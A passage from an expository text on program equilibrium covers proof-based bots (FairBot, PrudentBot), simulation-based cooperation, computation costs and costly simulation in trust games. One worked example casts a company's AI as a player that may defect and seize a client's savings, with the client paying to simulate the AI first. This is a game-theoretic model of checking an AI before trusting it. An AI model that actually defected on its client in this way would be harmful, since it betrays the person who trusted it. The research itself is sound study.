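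So far every search has cost the same, but a failed search may cost much more than a successful one. Let a successful search cost $s$ and a failed one $f$. DefectBot's share in the cooperative mixture becomes

$$\frac{s}{1 + s - f},$$

and the mixture exists only if $s < 2(1 - f)$. If a failed search costs 1 point or more, FairBot does no better than CooperateBot even against DefectBot, and the mixture disappears however cheap the successful searches are. Trying the right proof first lowers $s$ but not $f$.

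### What happens in a population

Duclaux and colleagues ran a related simulation without search costs. They used eight programs, including these three, and payoffs each 1 point lower than those here, which does not change the equilibria. The simulation followed replicator dynamics, in which a program becomes more common whenever it earns more than the average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one.

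One of their equilibria has CooperateBot at $2/3$ and DUPOC at $1/3$, which the three-program mixture approaches as $c$ goes to zero. When $c$ is zero, CooperateBot and DUPOC earn the same in a fully cooperative population, so the shares of the two programs can stay constant. Any positive $c$ makes CooperateBot earn more than DUPOC in that population.

In the three-program game, this changes where the population ends up. For any $c$ between 0 and $2/3$, a population close to the cooperative mixture spirals away from it. The linearized dynamics near that mixture have a matrix with trace $2c/3$ and determinant $c(2/3 - c)$, both positive, so small disturbances grow. CooperateBot spreads while DefectBot is rare, then DefectBot spreads by exploiting it, then FairBot recovers, and each swing is larger than the last. Almost every population that starts with all three programs ends up with only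 DefectBot. The larger library might behave differently, because its other programs also affect which programs gain from exploiting CooperateBot.

### Does PrudentBot fix it?

PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with it and a second proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues show that PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

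The search for a proof about DefectBot has to use a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because FairBot's own search for a proof fails. An inconsistent system would prove everything, so showing that FairBot's search fails requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself.

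A simpler program would decide only by what it can prove about the opponent's action toward itself. Barasz and colleagues prove that if such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. It can't distinguish the two, because both provably cooperate with it. To treat them differently, it would also have to check how the opponent acts toward some third program, which takes more computation.

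If each search lowers a player's payoff by $c$, two PrudentBots get $3 - 2c$ each. A player who avoids both searches by switching to CooperateBot now gets 0, but one who switches to FairBot runs only one search, keeps the other's cooperation, and gets $3 - c$. So for any $c > 0$, the PrudentBot pair is not an equilibrium either.

PrudentBot may be more useful in a mixture. Critch and colleagues suggest that it could drive out CooperateBots and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive, and they propose studying populations in which PrudentBot bears a cost for its additional search. Adding it to the three programs above, at a cost of $2c$, produces an equilibrium with no DefectBots for $c$ up to $1/2$. The shares are $1 - 4c/3$ for FairBot, $c$ for CooperateBot and $c/3$ for PrudentBot, and every program earns $3 - c$. At $c = 0.1$, both players cooperate in more than 99 percent of games.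 A small share of PrudentBots removes the advantage of skipping the check, but this mixture is also unstable under replicator dynamics.

These figures assume that PrudentBot behaves as it does when proofs can be any length. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that limits proofs to $k$ characters and uses the same proof system for both searches. Whether this version cooperates with DUPOC(k), or even with its own copy, is unknown. To cooperate, it needs a proof that the opponent's search fails against DefectBot, which may not fit within the limit. If the proof doesn't fit, both programs defect.

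Even the unlimited PrudentBot cooperates with a program that needs much less computation than FairBot. This program defects if the opponent's text is exactly DefectBot's and cooperates otherwise. PrudentBot can prove that the program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates. The program doesn't search for proofs; it only compares its opponent's text with DefectBot's, which is very short. Against the mixture of FairBot, CooperateBot and PrudentBot, it earns 3 minus the cost of that comparison, which is more than any of them earns as long as comparing texts has a lower cost than a proof search. An opponent can exploit the program by submitting DefectBot with a comment added.

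## Programs that simulate the other player

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. This works even if the opponent is a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

The simplest program of this kind runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. If both players submit it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever outputs an action. Oesterheld avoids this by adding a coin toss:

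1. With a small probability $\epsilon$, the program cooperates without running anything.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the action.

When two copies meet, each run in the chain has probability $\epsilon$ of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates and the earlier runs copy it, so both players cooperate every time. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, with the coin toss corresponding to the first round.

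The two programs needn't be identical to cooperate. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that the simulating program also cooperates with FairBot. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does, and Löb's theorem applies as it does to two FairBots.

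PrudentBot needs an adjustment because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability at least $\theta$, and it cooperates with the simulating program if $\theta \leq 1 - \epsilon$.

### What the chain costs

The chain has $1/\epsilon$ runs on average, counting the first, so $\epsilon = 0.05$ means an average of 20 runs. At that value, about one chain in 170 has more than 100 runs, so a program limited to 100 runs would occasionally reach its limit before the chain ended.

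In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) calls this back-and-forth simulation a little wasteful, since the programs gain nothing from it. Oesterheld largely agrees and suggests a compiler that recognizes the pattern and determines that the result is cooperation without running the simulations. The compiler would have to recognize only a few specific patterns, so it wouldn't need a general search for proofs.

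A larger $\epsilon$ shortens the chain but makes defection more attractive. DefectBot gets 4 with probability $\epsilon$ and 1 otherwise, for an average of $1 + 3\epsilon$. If computation is free, this is no better than cooperating as long as $\epsilon \leq 2/3$. Now suppose each run lowers the player's payoff by $r$, so that the running cost is $c = r/\epsilon$, and DefectBot costs nothing. Switching to DefectBot doesn't pay if

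$$3 - \frac{r}{\epsilon} \geq 1 + 3\epsilon, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \leq \epsilon(2 - 3\epsilon).$$

The right side is largest at $\epsilon = 1/3$, where the average chain has three runs and $r$ can be as high as $1/3$. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit on $r$ is about 0.09. Costly computation therefore rules out very small values of $\epsilon$ as well as large ones.

But CooperateBot undercuts this program at any positive price, just as it undercuts FairBot. The player doesn't even have to go that far. If a player uses $\epsilon_1$ and the opponent uses $\epsilon_2$, the player's program makes on average

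$$\frac{2 - \epsilon_1}{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 - \epsilon_1 \epsilon_2}$$

runs, which falls as $\epsilon_1$ rises. Moving from 0.05 to 0.10 against an opponent at 0.05 cuts the average from 20 runs to about 13, and both programs still cooperate every time. Each player therefore gains by raising their own $\epsilon$ all the way to 1, at which point the program is CooperateBot.

Oesterheld mentions that a program could defect against any opponent that never looks at the other program's code, but regards this repair as a hack. A player could get around it with a program that reads one character and then cooperates.

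Oesterheld is also unsure how bad it is to cooperate with CooperateBot. An opponent might choose at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and each later one cooperates only if the other player's program cooperates with the program before it. Defecting against CooperateBot would then be risky, because the second program defects against any program that does so. But if computation lowers a player's payoff, the opponent would rather submit CooperateBot every time, since it gets the same cooperation with less computation.

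As with FairBot, some cooperation survives if players randomize over which program to submit. Simulation has one advantage over proof search here, because simulating DefectBot takes only one extra run. Suppose the only choices are CooperateBot, DefectBot and the simulating program, and only the last has a running cost. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $r = 0.01$, there is an equilibrium in which each player submits the simulating program about 35 percent of the time, CooperateBot 56 percent and DefectBot 9 percent. Each player's payoff is then about 2.74. With $\epsilon = 1/3$, DefectBot's share falls to 3.5 percent and the payoff rises to about 2.9.

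### More players and shared random numbers

With three players, a program that simulates both opponents starts two chains, each of which can start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that for $\epsilon$ below $1/2$ the whole process halts with probability at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, which is about 5 percent at $\epsilon = 0.05$.

Giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 makes their simulations stop at the same number. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\epsilon$. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every player's program, including its own, with one or more numbers removed from the front of the sequence. The count works like the round number in a repeated game, so a program can respond to a whole history of simulated moves instead of only the last one.

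The programs still make a huge number of duplicate runs. With small $\epsilon$, their expected running time is infinite, even though they halt with probability 1. Storing and reusing the results fixes this, because each round then needs only one run per player. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the average is 38 simulated runs for two players and 57 for three. This partly replaces running time with memory use, which Halpern and Pass's complexity function can also count.

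With shared random numbers, simulating programs can reach any payoffs that the players could get from a joint lottery over actions, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. This result is close to Tennenholtz's folk theorem, but the players must agree on the random sequence and on $\epsilon$, and the programs must punish anyone who uses private random numbers.

Without shared random numbers, simulating programs can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem covers. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates. If all three cooperate, they get 10 gold pieces each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9.

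Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability $3/4$. The other two programs simulate it with their own random numbers, so each simulation shows a defection three quarters of the time, independently of the other simulation and of the first pirate's actual move. If each program hires a lawyer whenever its simulation shows a defection, both hire one in only $9/16$ of games, and the first pirate averages 10.75. No punishment lowers this average below about 10.66, so the first pirate gains on average by deviating, whatever the punishment. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to essentially all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it.

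The Prisoner's Dilemma used here avoids this problem. Each player's payoff is the sum of two parts, 3 points if the other player cooperates and 1 point for defecting. Cooper and colleagues prove that private random numbers are enough when payoffs add up in this way. Any payoffs the players can reach by randomizing independently are then available, as long as each player gets more than their minimax.

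Their results also cover games in which only one player needs to simulate the other. In one example, player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 then either returns 4 dollars and keeps 2, or keeps all 6. Player 2 submits a program that always returns 4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if both runs return 4.

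One test wouldn't be enough. If player 2's program kept everything a quarter of the time, it would pass a single test with probability $3/4$, and player 2 would average 2.25, which is more than 2. With two tests, the average drops to about 1.69. But if testing reduces player 1's payoff at all, player 1 does better to skip the tests, and player 2 can then keep all 6.

### Paying to simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) is the most direct treatment of costly simulation. It adds one option to an ordinary two-player game. Player 1 can pay $c$ to learn which action player 2 will take, and then plays a best response to it. Player 2 doesn't know whether player 1 has done this.

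In their main example, a client has 100 thousand dollars in savings and considers letting a company's AI manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of 50 and the client and the company split it. If it defects, the company takes all 150. In thousands of dollars, with the client's payoff first:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
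| **Simulate** | $25 - c$, 25 | $-c$, 0 |

Without simulation, the client and the company make no deal, because the company would defect if the client trusted it. With $c = 7$, there is also an equilibrium in which the company defects with probability $7/100$, while the client simulates with probability $5/6$ and trusts without simulating with probability $1/6$.

To check this, let $d$ be the probability that the company defects. Trusting blindly gives the client $25 - 125d$ on average, and simulating gives $25(1 - d) - 7$. These are equal when $d = 0.07$, and both are then worth 16.25. The company gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not the client simulates. By defecting it gets 150 if the client trusts blindly and nothing if the client simulates, for an average of $150 \times 1/6 = 25$. So neither side can gain by changing strategy. Compared with no deal, the company gains 25 and the client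 gains 16.25.

The client still runs simulations when they cost money because the company sometimes defects, so simulating it can still tell the client something. The client loses money to the remaining uncertainty as well as to the simulations. Its payoff is $25 - 1.25c$, so each extra dollar of simulation cost $c$ lowers the payoff by 1.25 dollars.

The no-deal equilibrium still exists. If the company defects at least 72 percent of the time, a simulation is too unlikely to find cooperation to be worth 7, so the client leaves without running one.

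### What happens when the price changes

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of simulation as the difference between what player 1 could get by knowing player 2's action in advance and what player 1 can get without knowing it:

$$V(\pi_2) = \sum_b \pi_2(b) \max_a u_1(a,b) \;-\; \max_a \sum_b \pi_2(b)\, u_1(a,b),$$

where $\pi_2(b)$ is the probability that player 2 takes action $b$. They prove that player 1 simulates some of the time, but not always, only if $V = c$. If $V$ were smaller, simulating would be a waste, and if it were larger, player 1 would always simulate. An equilibrium of the original game survives the new option exactly when $V \leq c$.

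Lowering the simulation cost $c$ usually doesn't lead to more simulation. If $c$ falls from 7 to 3.5, the client still simulates with probability $5/6$, and the company halves its rate of defection to 3.5 percent. The client's probabilities don't change because they have to keep the company indifferent, and the company's payoffs don't depend on $c$. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, player 1's strategy stays the same between a finite number of breakpoints in $c$, while player 2's changes linearly with $c$.

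In the trust game, the simulation equilibrium lasts until $c = 20$, where the client's gain falls to zero. Above that, only the no-deal equilibria remain. In any game, a large enough $c$ makes simulation pointless and restores the original equilibria. If someone subsidizes simulation so that $c$ is negative, player 1 always simulates, and player 2 in effect commits to an action first.

Kovařík and colleagues call a game a generalized trust game if letting player 2 commit to an action would make both players better off than in any of the game's equilibria. Leaving aside certain games with ties, they prove that if simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, allowing it gives such a game an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium without simulation.

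In other games, simulation can do harm. In one of their examples, two people can start a business that earns them 100 each, and player 2 protects the profits with a four-letter password. Player 1 has almost no chance of guessing it, since there are 456,976 possibilities, and a wrong guess leads to jail. But if player 1 can learn the password by simulating player 2 for less than 100, player 1 does better by stealing, because a successful theft leaves player 1 with 200. Player 2 expects this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the 100 they could have earned.

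Even free and voluntary simulation can hurt the player who has the option. In another example, player 2 has a dominant action without simulation, and player 1 gets 2 while player 2 gets 1. Letting player 1 simulate player 2 for free adds an equilibrium in which player 2 takes a different action, knowing that player 1 will see it and adapt. In that equilibrium, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2.

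In other games, an intermediate simulation cost is best. The deal is unfair to player 1 if player 1 never simulates, and unfair to player 2 if player 1 always does. If both players can refuse to take part, they need a cost at which player 1 simulates only some of the time.

The model has two restrictions that matter a lot for program equilibrium. Only one player can simulate, so there is no chain of simulations to run. And the simulator always plays a best response to what it learns, so it can't accept a lower payoff to reward cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to either action is to defect. The simulator therefore gains nothing from simulating, and if simulating lowers its payoff at all, nobody simulates and both players defect. Programs like Oesterheld's get cooperation in that game because they commit to copying the opponent even when defecting would give them a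 higher payoff.

### When the simulator can't predict the dice

Kovařík and colleagues also assume that a simulation reveals the exact action, including the result of any randomizing, but reading a program's code may show only the probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this case and finds that costly simulation no longer helps in the basic trust game.

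They use slightly different payoffs, again in thousands of dollars. If the client trusts and the AI cooperates, the client and the company each get 20. If the AI defects, the client loses 100 and the company gains 100. Simulation costs 2. Once the client has paid for the simulation, it can't recover that money, so trusting is worthwhile if the AI cooperates at least $5/6$ of the time. The company therefore has no reason to submit an AI that cooperates more often than that. But at $5/6$ the client only breaks even before counting the cost of the simulation, so simulating loses 2 overall. The client therefore won't simulate, and there is no deal.

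Simulation can work if the client can trust the company partially. Suppose partial trust gives each side 10 if the AI cooperates, but gives the client −25 and the company 25 if the AI defects. The company then has to keep the AI cooperating at least about 88 percent of the time, because below that rate a client who simulates would switch to partial trust. At 88 percent, full trust is worth about 5.9 to the client, which is more than the client loses by running the simulation.

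In equilibrium, the company submits the 88 percent AI most of the time, but 8 percent of the time it submits an AI that always defects. The client simulates the AI about 31 percent of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without checking. Compared with no deal, the client gains about 3.4 and the company about 17.2.

It can also help if a simulation shows only the probabilities of the other player's choices and not their random outcomes. Such a simulation can't reveal a randomly chosen password, so the business in the earlier example can go ahead. The 2024 paper also finds that simulation helps in some games where the players need to coordinate as well as trust each other, but proves that deciding whether it helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard.
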